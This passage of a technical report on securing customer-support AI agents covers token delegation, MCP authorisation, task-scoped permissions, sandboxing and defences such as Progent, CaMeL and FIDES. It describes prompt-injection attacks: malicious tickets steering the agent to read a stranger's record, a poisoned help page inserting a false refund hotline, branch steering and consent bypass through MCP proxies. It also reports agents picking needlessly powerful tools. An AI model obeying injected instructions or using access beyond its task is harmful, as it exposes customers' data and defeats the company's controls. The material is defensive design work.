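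Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. The AI gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the model developer, so the developer can identify the gateway but not the agent behind it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest signing the individual messages in such cases, so that the agent's signature stays intact as the message passes through intermediaries. To stop an attacker from copying a signed message and sending it again, they recommend short lifetimes, unique message numbers and a named recipient. Signing doesn't help if the model developer accepts only an API key. The company's best option then is to keep the key in the gateway and make each agent authenticate to the gateway with its own certificate.

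### Recording who the agent acts for

The certificate proves that the support agent is calling, but the tool server must also check whether the agent is acting for Maria. An arrangement in which one party lets another act for it with some of its permissions is called delegation, and the usual standard for it is OAuth 2.0. An authorisation server, here the company's own, determines what a program may do for someone and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service it is calling.

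Four fields in the token matter most. The subject is the person the program acts for, and the actor is the program currently acting. The audience is the service that should accept the token. The scope lists what the token permits.

OAuth token exchange, a published standard since 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another. When Maria clicks the button, her support console sends the agent a token with Maria as its subject and the agent as its audience. The database tool server would reject this token because it is not the token's audience. The agent sends the token to the authorisation server, proves its identity with its certificate, and requests a token that the tool server will accept. The authorisation server checks that Maria is allowed to see customer records and that the agent is allowed to act for her. The tool server makes a similar exchange before it queries the database.

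In the table below, the ticket number is invented and the scopes are in plain words.

| Hop | Subject | Actor | Audience | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria's console to the support agent | Maria | None | Support agent | Answer ticket 4812 |
| Support agent to the database tool server | Maria | Support agent | Database tool server | Look up the customer on ticket 4812 |
| Database tool server to the database | Maria | Database tool server, with the support agent listed behind it | Customer database | Read that customer's record |

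The last token contains the whole chain, so an investigator can see that the tool server read the record for the agent, which was working for Maria. Under the standard, though, earlier actors are listed for information only, so the database should base its decision on Maria and the tool server, not the agent. The tool server or the authorisation server therefore has to enforce any limit specific to the agent earlier, when it handles the agent's request.

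Real scopes are often cruder than those in the table. A typical one, such as "customers:read", covers all 200,000 records. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can describe permissions in more detail. The token exchange standard doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink at each exchange, so the company has to write that rule into its authorisation server.

The last hop, from the tool server to the database, is often the weakest because many databases accept only their own accounts and passwords. The tool server then has to log in with its own database account, so the database's log shows only the tool server. To make the query traceable to Maria and the agent, the tool server can record both in its own log with a request number and attach the same number to the query.

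No employee asks the agent to handle tickets that arrive overnight, so the agent should get a token for itself, with no employee as the subject. Naming a team leader as the subject would be misleading. The customer isn't the subject either, because customers have no accounts in the company's identity system.

In the earlier example of a malicious ticket, an attacker asks for a stranger's address. With token exchange, the log would correctly show that the agent read the stranger's record for Maria. Whether the tool server allows the lookup depends on how the scope of the agent's token request was set. If ordinary code copies the customer number from the helpdesk's record of who sent the ticket, the token covers only the attacker's own record. If the model picks the customer after reading the ticket, the authorisation server may issue a valid token for the wrong person. Kasselman and colleagues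 expect a planning step to turn the agent's task into a list of permissions, but their proposal does not specify how to do this. For the support agent, this planning step probably matters more than the token format.

### Forwarded and stolen tokens

Developers can avoid all these exchanges by giving the agent one token and letting every service pass it along. For this to work, the token's audience must include every service, or the services must ignore the audience. The helpdesk vendor's tool server would then receive a token that also opens the customer database. A dishonest employee at the vendor, or an attacker in its systems, could use the token to read customer records, and the database would log the support agent as the reader.

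Giving each service its own token confines a leak to that service. But if these are bearer tokens, a thief who finds one in a log or crash dump can use it from anywhere until it expires. Attackers used stolen tokens this way in 2025, after taking them from Salesloft's Drift chatbot.

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is one way to make such a token. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. For each request, the agent signs a short proof containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint, and it can reject a proof whose number it has already received. A thief who copies the token but not the private key can't produce a new proof.

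DPoP does not sign the request body, so it does not protect it from a compromised intermediary. HTTP message signatures can protect the body by including a hash of it. Neither method stops an attacker who runs code inside the agent, since that code can use the agent's private key. They also don't block instructions from the malicious ticket, because the legitimate agent signs the requests that carry them with its own key.

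### What MCP requires

The support agent reaches most of its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current rules date from 28 July 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth but makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server may have no access control. The authorisation rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process instead gets its credentials from its environment, often as an API key in an environment variable.

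For a web-based server that does use authorisation, a first connection goes like this:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the agent where to find the right authorisation server, ideally with the scopes that the request needs.
2. The agent asks the authorisation server for a token and names the MCP server in a field called "resource".
3. The user approves the request in a browser.
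4. The agent receives a token and sends it with every request from then on.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this server.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers must reject tokens that weren't issued for them and must not pass on the ones they receive. If a tool server calls another service, the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that call. Each hop therefore has its own token, as in Maria's request, though the core rules don't require token exchange or a record of the actor.

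Some of the protection depends on choices outside MCP. The agent must fill in the "resource" field, but this limits the token only if the authorisation server supports the field. MCP recommends short token lifetimes but does not require them. The standard request format carries a bearer token, so a company that wants DPoP has to arrange it separately.

Permissions also tend to build up. If the agent needs an extra scope partway through a task, the Model Context Protocol recommends requesting it along with all the scopes the agent requested before. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as a clarification for long-running tasks, which would otherwise lose permissions they still need. But by the end of a long ticket, the agent may hold a token that covers every step when it needs permissions only for the last one.

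A version of the confused deputy problem also arises in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some MCP tool servers act as proxies for another firm's service and use a single client ID there for all their users. Suppose Maria has already approved such a proxy, and the other firm's site has stored her approval. An attacker registers a program with the proxy and sends Maria a link. When she clicks it, the site matches the proxy's ID to her stored approval and skips the consent page. The attacker's program then receives a code that it can trade for a token to act as Maria. MCP therefore requires such proxies to get each user's consent for each newly registered program.

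Users who see too many consent pages start clicking "allow" without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated authorisation prompts are a major complaint among companies that use MCP. An optional MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, moves the decision from each employee to the company's identity provider, the system that handles its logins.

This is useful for the helpdesk vendor's tool server, which has its own authorisation server. Maria logs in once. Her client program sends proof of the login to the company's identity provider and receives a token called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes it as a short-lived signed statement that a particular user may let a particular program access one service with certain scopes. The client exchanges this statement for an access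 token at the vendor's authorisation server. The company can refuse to issue these statements for tool servers it hasn't approved, so Maria can't connect to them.

The extension is opt-in under the Model Context Protocol, and not every client supports it. It also starts with a person's login, so it doesn't help the agent that handles tickets overnight. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a method for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement about the agent, which the agent exchanges for an access token. The platform gives each agent its own identifier and never reuses it, so a new agent can't inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove from an old one.

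### Standards and drafts

Some of these methods are finished standards, while others may still change. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone submit a draft, and each draft expires within six months. A working group can adopt a draft to develop it further, but adoption doesn't make it a standard.

| Method | Status in October 2026 |
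| --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange and DPoP | Published IETF standards |
| SPIFFE | Published specifications from outside the IETF, already in wide use |
| MCP authorisation | Current but optional; relies on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable MCP extension, off by default; relies on the ID-JAG draft |
| ID-JAG | Draft of the IETF's OAuth working group |
| Kasselman and colleagues' framework for agents | Adopted by an IETF working group, which has replaced it with a draft of its own |
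| Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant | One author's draft, from August 2026 |

ID-JAG is more mature than its draft status suggests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, included the MCP extension in an event where companies tested whether their products worked together. A company could reasonably use ID-JAG now if its vendors support it, though it would probably have to change some details later.

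NIST is looking at how to combine identity and authorization standards for AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They listed MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the standards to try, and asked how to recognise an agent, manage its keys, record delegation, and set least privilege for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict.

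*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and says that they have shaped a planned demonstration project. The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI". The page still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

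In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues want to begin with agents inside a company, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave public-facing agents for possible later work. The support agent belongs partly to each group, so the plan only partly fits it. The customer exemption in NIST's zero trust tenets also only partly applies to it.

### What an agent's identity covers

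One question in the concept paper is which information is essential to an agent's identity. The support agent consists of code, a system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), tools and a hosted model, and it often works for a particular employee. A change to any of these can change what the agent does.

Kasselman and colleagues give the identity to the program and treat the model as a separate service that the program consults. This matches how agents work, since the model returns text and the program then makes the call to the database. They also want the identifier to remain stable, because permissions and logs refer to it. If it included a hash of the system prompt, correcting a typo in the prompt would create a new agent with no permissions or history.

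Others who commented on the NIST paper find this too narrow. Aegis Labs (2026) argues that agents are neither people nor service accounts and need a third category with its own authorisation rules. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence that the agent behaves safely, and proposes certifying agents before they may act in sensitive settings. They have a point, because the model chooses which call the program makes. The same code could handle the malicious ticket quite differently with a different model, and a certificate for the code alone would not reflect that difference.

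A workable compromise is to keep the name stable and record the parts that change as attributes. The issuing system can check these attributes before it issues a certificate, and policies can refer to them. For example, the company could let the support agent read customer records only while it runs an approved prompt. How much the company can rely on this approach depends on the evidence available for each part.

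| Part | What the company can check | What it still can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Hash of the container image | Whether the approved code has a hidden flaw |
| System prompt | Hash of the approved text | How the model will interpret it alongside a new ticket |
| Tools | Hash of each approved manifest | What code runs on a vendor's server |
| Embedding model | Hash of the weights | What the model learned in training |
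| Hosted model | Name or version that the developer reports | Whether the same weights are still behind that name |
| Employee | A recent login | Whether she wanted this particular lookup |

The row for the hosted model is the most troublesome because the developer can replace the model without changing its name. The support agent would still have the same image hash, prompt and tool manifests. SPIRE would renew its certificate, and the authorisation server would continue to issue tokens for it. The agent's identity would not show if the new model were more likely to follow instructions in a ticket.

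Secure hardware could in principle sign a statement of which weights a server has loaded, but the developer would have to offer this and give customers a hash to compare it with. Until then, the company has to trust the developer about which model is running, though it can make sure that its own gateway logs every switch to another model.

The remaining evidence is the agent's behaviour. Every few hours, the company can rerun the old tickets it uses to test updates, with some malicious ones added. If the results get worse, the system that issues the agent's certificate can refuse to renew it. This would catch a large change in the model fairly quickly, but occasional false alarms would stop the agent from answering customers.

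## Limiting what an agent can do

Once the customer database can distinguish the support agent from every other program, the company has to decide what the agent may access. Many companies decide by role. Support staff read customer records, so the agent gets a token that can read all 200,000 customer records. The alternative is to base access on the task, which here is a single ticket.

### Permissions for one ticket

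In ticket 4812, a customer asks why a parcel is late. The agent has to read the ticket, search the help pages, look up the order and send one reply. The table compares an access token that covers the whole support role with one that covers only this ticket. The details are illustrative.

| Limit | Role-wide token | Token for ticket 4812 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Everything the support team uses, including refunds and account merging | Read ticket, search help pages, look up customer, send reply |
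| Records | 200,000 | 1 |
| Fields | Every column, including date of birth and payment details | Name, email address, order status, delivery date |
| Recipients | Any email address | The address on the customer's record |
| Duration | A 12-hour shift | Until the ticket closes, or 15 minutes |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists similar levels and adds that when an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the second agent should get only the access it needs for that part.

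In plain pseudocode, the policy for the ticket looks like this:

```
policy for ticket 4812
  expires: when the ticket closes, or after 15 minutes
  anything not listed: deny

  allow read_ticket    if ticket = 4812
  allow search_help    if collection = "public help pages"
  allow read_customer  if customer = sender_of(4812)
                       return only name, email, order_status, delivery_date
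  allow send_email     if to = email_on_record(sender_of(4812))
                       and there are no attachments
                       at most once
```

As with the scope of a token, "sender_of" has to take the customer number from the helpdesk's record, not from the text of the ticket. For the same reason, the reply goes to the address on record, not to one given in the ticket.

The tool servers enforce these limits in ordinary code, outside the model. "You can't expect the model to protect itself," Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal said at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026).

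Under this policy, the earlier malicious ticket fails, because a fooled agent can reach only the attacker's own record. The policy helps less against an attacker who takes over the agent's program and waits. If the agent handles 500 tickets a day, the attacker sees up to 500 customers' records a day. The authorisation server must also be able to issue a token for any customer, so it now has the broad access that the agent used to have. This is still an improvement, because the authorisation server doesn't read tickets.

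Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every ticket. Li and colleagues support two other methods. A language model can infer the limits from a description of the task, or engineers can prepare templates for common jobs. Templates suit a support desk well because it probably has a few dozen types of ticket, and code can fill in the ticket and customer numbers.

### How much task-scoped permissions remove

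*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared role-wide and task-scoped permissions on 600 synthetic office tasks at a fictional company. Each task came with a list of which of 15 permissions it needed, and each permission had a risk weight from one to three. Limiting an agent to its department's permissions cut the weighted total by 27.9% compared with granting all 15. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the necessary permissions increased the reduction to 84.4%.

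That 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed. Of the 100 tasks set aside for testing, 23% lost at least one. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that were necessary) to be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions.

Better prediction would remove only some of the excess risk, because some of the permissions were too broad. One permission, to read the database, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk, and Noyan recommends splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. Similarly, the support company's database tool server has to treat "read this customer" and "read any customer" as separate permissions before any system can select which one to grant.

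All 600 tasks were legitimate, and Noyan warns that the predicting model will grant too much access if an attacker tampers with the task description. The support agent is especially exposed because a stranger writes the ticket that describes its task. With templates, a misleading ticket can at most make the system pick the wrong template.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) used six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work with malicious instructions planted in the data they read. By AgentDojo's measure, attacks succeeded more often under broad permissions than under permissions limited to the task, by 58 percentage points when each pair of runs shared the same beginning and by 33 when the runs were independent. This is weak evidence of the effect's size, because the test used one small model, the researchers wrote the narrow permissions themselves, and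 in one of the six tasks the agent never reached the planted instructions.

Agents can't be relied on to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Training helps. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to use only the authority each task required, and its rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They intend this training to complement permission checks. It reduces careless mistakes, but an attacker may still be able to persuade the model to use more authority than it needs.

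### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

The policy for ticket 4812 applies to each call separately, which works only because the policy is narrow. Suppose the company also lets the agent search internal notes on how large a refund to offer, and a customer asks the agent to explain the refund rules in full. The policy allows the agent to search the notes and to email the customer, so both calls pass. Together they give the customer the company's negotiating limits. To prevent this, the system that checks the email must also check what the agent read beforehand.

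In 2025, software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination of agent capabilities: access to untrusted content, access to private data and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data out. One agent should therefore never have all three capabilities.

The support agent has all three because its job is to read strangers' tickets, look up customers and send email. It could not do that job if the rule were strictly enforced.

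Noyan measured the effects of simpler bans on combinations of permissions. One ban stopped agents that could read the database from sending web requests, and another stopped them from using external email. Each ban exempted departments whose normal work required the combination. When the bans applied to everything a role allowed, without predicting what each task needed, they cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics.

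Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 could have been allowed because they did not need both halves of the forbidden pair. They failed because the role included both. Noyan suggests blocking an agent from using one half only after it has used the other, but did not test this. Neither approach would help the support agent much, because the fictional company's customer success department was exempt from the email ban. Its staff send renewal proposals to customers.

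Weakening one of the three elements is more practical. Under the policy for ticket 4812, the agent can communicate with the outside only by writing to the person whose data it has read. The company could also block the agent from communicating with the outside and have an employee send the replies. Limiting outgoing network traffic also helps by closing routes other than email.

The rule also misses some attacks. The false refund hotline attack from the first section needs only a poisoned document and an outgoing email, not private data. An attacker who persuades the agent to issue a refund doesn't need outside communication.

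In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the software-security foundation OWASP's list of the main risks for agents. The list includes a principle wider than least privilege, called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as "only granting agents the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency also limits how much it decides by itself. For example, the company might give the agent the privilege of issuing refunds of up to 50 euros. Least agency covers whether the agent may decide on a refund alone or only suggest one to Maria.

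For ticket 4812, ordinary code can look up the sender's order and fill in the address, so the model can write the reply without choosing the record or the recipient.

### Progent: rules written for each task

Fixed code works for predictable tickets. Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that need more freedom. The simplest to add to an existing agent is *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a check between the agent and its tools.

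A Progent policy is a list of rules much like the pseudocode above. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. When the agent makes a call, Progent finds the rules for that tool and applies any that forbid the call before any that allow it. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call and returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The policy can change as the agent learns more:

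1. After a tool call, the policy model sees the request and the call, but not the result, and decides whether the policy might need to change.
2. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies.
4. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it only narrows the old one. Any expansion needs approval.

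A new policy P′ counts as a narrowing of policy P if P also allows every call that P′ allows. An attacker who fools the policy model can therefore get it to propose an expansion, but cannot pass the expansion off as a narrowing.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Task completion changed little on either. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Newer models are less vulnerable to begin with. On AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

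Progent assumes that the user is honest and that attacks arrive through the data. But the person writing to the support agent may be the attacker. The company would therefore have to treat its own instruction, such as "answer ticket 4812 for its sender", as the trusted request and the ticket as untrusted data. Any unusual customer request would then count as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks that change only the agent's text, and the refund hotline example fits both categories. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people often make mistakes when writing them by hand.

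### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted data cannot rewrite

Progent lets a model read an attacker's text and then checks what the model does. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that plans the work. This privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

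For the support agent, the program might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4812)
record = read_customer(sender_of(4812))
topic  = quarantined_model("Delivery, refund or other?", ticket)
if topic = "other": pass_to_staff(4812) and stop
pages  = search_help(topic)
reply  = quarantined_model("Answer the ticket", ticket, pages, record)
send_email(to = record.email, body = reply)
```

The privileged model writes these lines before anyone opens the ticket, so nothing in the ticket can add a second "read_customer" line. The ticket can affect only the values of "topic" and "reply".

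Those values could still do harm, so CaMeL also attaches "capabilities" to every value. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which let a program use an object, these are tags that record where a value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call. The tags stay with a value even when a model extracts it from a longer text. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address remains marked as untrusted. The support company could therefore refuse to send customer data to any address that came from a ticket.

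An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. For example, a ticket that describes a late parcel as a refund case can make the program take its refund branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. The extended system guarantees that untrusted data cannot create new branches, but not that the program takes the right one.

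Longer plans give an attacker more branches to steer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and about 24 branches that depended on a language model's answer, compared with 5 calls and 2 such branches in AgentDojo.

*SoK* (2026), a survey, adds that CaMeL needs a trusted request and correct policies, and that attackers may still combine flows that the policies permit individually. CaMeL would not stop the refund hotline from reaching the customer either. The tags show that "reply" draws on the poisoned help page, but it also draws on the customer's ticket, which is untrusted too. If the company refused to send any text with an untrusted source, it could never answer a customer.

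CaMeL is also harder to adopt than Progent. Shi and colleagues point out that it requires changes inside the agent and affects task completion.

A related design, ACE, extends the separation to tool descriptions. *SPA* (2026) explains that ACE's planner works with abstract tools, which specify what the task requires, and never receives the names or descriptions of the installed tools. A malicious tool server therefore can't use a tool description to give the planner instructions.

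### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels every piece of data and calculates new labels whenever a program combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES.

FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If text is based on two sources, only people on both sources' lists may read it.

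This solves the problem of the internal refund notes. The customer and the support staff may read the customer's record, but only the staff may read the notes, so only the staff may read a reply that draws on both. FIDES therefore blocks the email to the customer, even though the agent was allowed to make both calls.

The system checks two policies before a call. The first allows an important action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

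The integrity policy would stop an ordinary agent from working once it had read a ticket, because everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a named variable and giving the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or use a separate model to answer a question about its contents. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, too little to contain a hidden instruction, so a company may choose to pass it to the planning model.

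Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. The next table gives the share of tasks that each completed when there was no attack.

| Simulated environment | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
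| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The first two columns show roughly how much performance an ordinary agent loses when it is forbidden to act on untrusted data. FIDES recovers part of that loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

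Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and FIDES blocked the payment because the file was untrusted. Much of customer support also requires following instructions in untrusted text, since customers write in to get something done.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and might well label its own help pages as trusted. FIDES also doesn't prevent an observer from inferring private information from the agent's actions. If the agent sends one form letter to customers in arrears and another to everyone else, anyone who sees which letter a customer got can tell whether that customer is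 in arrears.

Newer work tries to apply the labels less broadly. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which traces untrusted data through models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether such data influenced the sensitive arguments of a call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected each call and drops the labels of the rest. For an agent based on the model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes, and kept almost all the labels that mattered for stopping attacks. But Sightline's method replaces a guarantee with an estimate, and an attacker could look for cases the estimate gets wrong.

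### Granting permissions step by step

All of this requires knowing what access a task needs before the agent starts, which is often impossible. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a coworker's email says. Until the agent opens the email, nobody knows that the task involves reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack. The usual response is to give the agent very little access at first and grant more as the work requires it.

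Progent's experiments on the AgentDojo benchmark partly test step-by-step granting, which worked fairly well there. When the first policy stayed fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When Progent updated the policy and accepted every expansion, the rate dropped to 1.0% and the agent completed more tasks. Accepting expansions did not itself improve security, since rejecting all of them gave a slightly lower attack rate. The rate probably fell because most updates narrowed the policy, for example by limiting messages to one recipient once the agent had learned who that was. Only 6% of updates expanded it.

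However, AgentDojo's tasks are short. In a longer task, the agent has more chances to request extra permissions, and judging calls one at a time becomes dangerous again. An agent working on a ticket might seem justified in asking to read a second order, then an older account, then the account of a family member at the same address. Each request looks like a small addition to the last, but by the end the agent can read several people's records. A company can guard against this by setting a limit before the agent reads the ticket, such as "never more than one customer", and by withdrawing each permission after the step that needed it.

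The source of a request also matters. ROPE, a defence described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), accepts a sensitive value only if it comes from the user, an explicitly authorised source, or an authoritative record about the user. The support company could use a similar rule for expanding an agent's access. If the company's own database shows that the parcel was split into two shipments, the agent can access the second one automatically. If a second account is mentioned only in the ticket, the agent has to ask a person.

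Granting an agent permissions step by step works when the company can check the reason for each new permission against its own data. If the only reason is text from the customer, this approach moves the decision to whoever approves the permissions.

### Human approval as a permission

Officials disagree about how often a person should have to approve an agent's actions. At the conference that MeriTalk covered, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff to involve someone at every step, and preferred narrow privileges and continuous monitoring.

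Rojas has the stronger case for routine work. If the support agent handles 500 tickets a day with four calls each, somebody has to approve 2,000 calls. At ten seconds each, that takes more than five and a half hours, and hardly anyone would still be reading carefully by the end. Evidence on this approval fatigue is limited. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to fatigue and expose people to manipulation, but they did not measure either effect.

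Shi and colleagues tested two extremes of human review. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But they assumed the reviewer understood security and would always reject a malicious address, so the result shows what perfect attention could achieve. Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from the opposite case, in which the system approved everything, as a reviewer who had stopped reading would. Three kinds of attack designed to exploit automatic approval raised the rate only slightly. Approving everything did little damage in these tests, probably because the policy model seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. The reviewer would matter more against attackers who are better at fooling that model.

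Approval is most useful when requests are rare and the reviewer can check them. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to merge two accounts. Maria's screen should show both accounts, and also show that the request came from the ticket and that the sender has logged in to only one of them. She can then call the owner of the second account on the number in the company's records. A prompt that reads "Allow the agent to update customer data?" doesn't give her the details she needs to check the request.

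Her approval should work like any other narrow permission. It should cover one merger of those two accounts and expire after a few minutes. The tool server should reject the call if the agent changes either account number after she approves it. Otherwise an attacker could get approval for a harmless request and use it for a different one.

Even a careful reviewer will miss some attacks. A reply containing the false refund hotline looks normal, and Maria would notice the wrong number only if she compared it with a trusted list. Code can make that comparison on every email. Overnight, when nobody is there to approve actions, the agent should pass the ticket to the morning staff and let its permissions expire.

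## Separating agents, tools, data and networks

The limits on ticket 4812 work because the tool servers enforce them. If the support agent's program can also connect directly to the customer database, an attacker who takes over the program can try to bypass the tool server and its one-record rule. Segmentation blocks such direct connections by allowing only listed connections between parts of the system. It also limits the damage when a malicious component passes every check before installation.

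### Twelve services and one gateway

Suppose the company runs twelve services for its agent (an illustrative number). On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, an attacker who takes over one service has a path to the other eleven. The company then sorts them into four segments of three:

| Segment | Services |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Support agent, support console, ticket queue |
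| Knowledge | Index tool server, document index, embedding model |
| Customer data | Database tool server, customer database, backup service |
| Outside contact | Email tool server, helpdesk connector, attachment reader |

An attacker who has compromised the email tool server now has two neighbours to attack instead of eleven. The real exposure is slightly larger because services in different segments still have to work together. For example, the agent must be able to call the database tool server, so an attacker who controls the agent can call it too, but can request only what that server permits.

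If the company also routes the agent's tool calls through its AI gateway, which stores credentials for all four segments, an attacker who controls the gateway can reach all twelve services. Adding up the services at risk from each possible starting point gives 24 for the twelve services and 12 for the gateway, so the gateway accounts for a third of the total despite being one of thirteen components. Attackers also have more reason to target the gateway than the other components, and they have already targeted the LiteLLM gateway package.

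The company could run one gateway per segment, so that a compromised gateway exposes only three services. It would then have four gateways to maintain, and one malicious update could still reach all of them if they run the same software. It would take less work to keep only the model keys in the gateway and have the agent present its own token to each tool server.

### Processes and containers

Operating systems stop one program from reading another's memory. A container also gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. As a compromise, software such as gVisor handles most of a container's kernel requests itself.

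Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code: three based on microVMs, one on gVisor and one on ordinary containers. The container product shared the host's kernel, as its design implies. The microVMs had their own kernels, but code inside one of them, arrakis, could reach 12 of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks, the most of the five products. Code could reach 11 in the container product and 5 in the gVisor product. The researchers point out that reaching a feature does not mean an attacker can exploit it.

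The products also differed in how quickly they passed on security fixes. Some were up to date, but one had gone 471 days without updating its underlying microVM software. A buyer should probably ask about updates before the type of sandbox. The study covers a company running untrusted code on its own machines, not attacks between customers of a shared service.

MicroVMs use little enough memory and start quickly enough to be used freely. *Firecracker*, a paper on the microVM software of that name, reports a memory overhead of under 5 MB and a start-up time of under 125 milliseconds.

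The support company can run the agent and each of its own tool servers in separate containers, with read-only files and no administrator rights. The attachment reader should run in a microVM, because strangers choose the files it opens. The company can start a new microVM for each attachment and delete it afterwards.

An unexpected process or an attempt to write to a read-only file suggests that something has gone wrong, but stronger isolation can make such signs harder to see. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that customers' security software could not see inside the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. The support company should therefore arrange for logs to leave the sandbox before it deploys the agent.

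### Network connections

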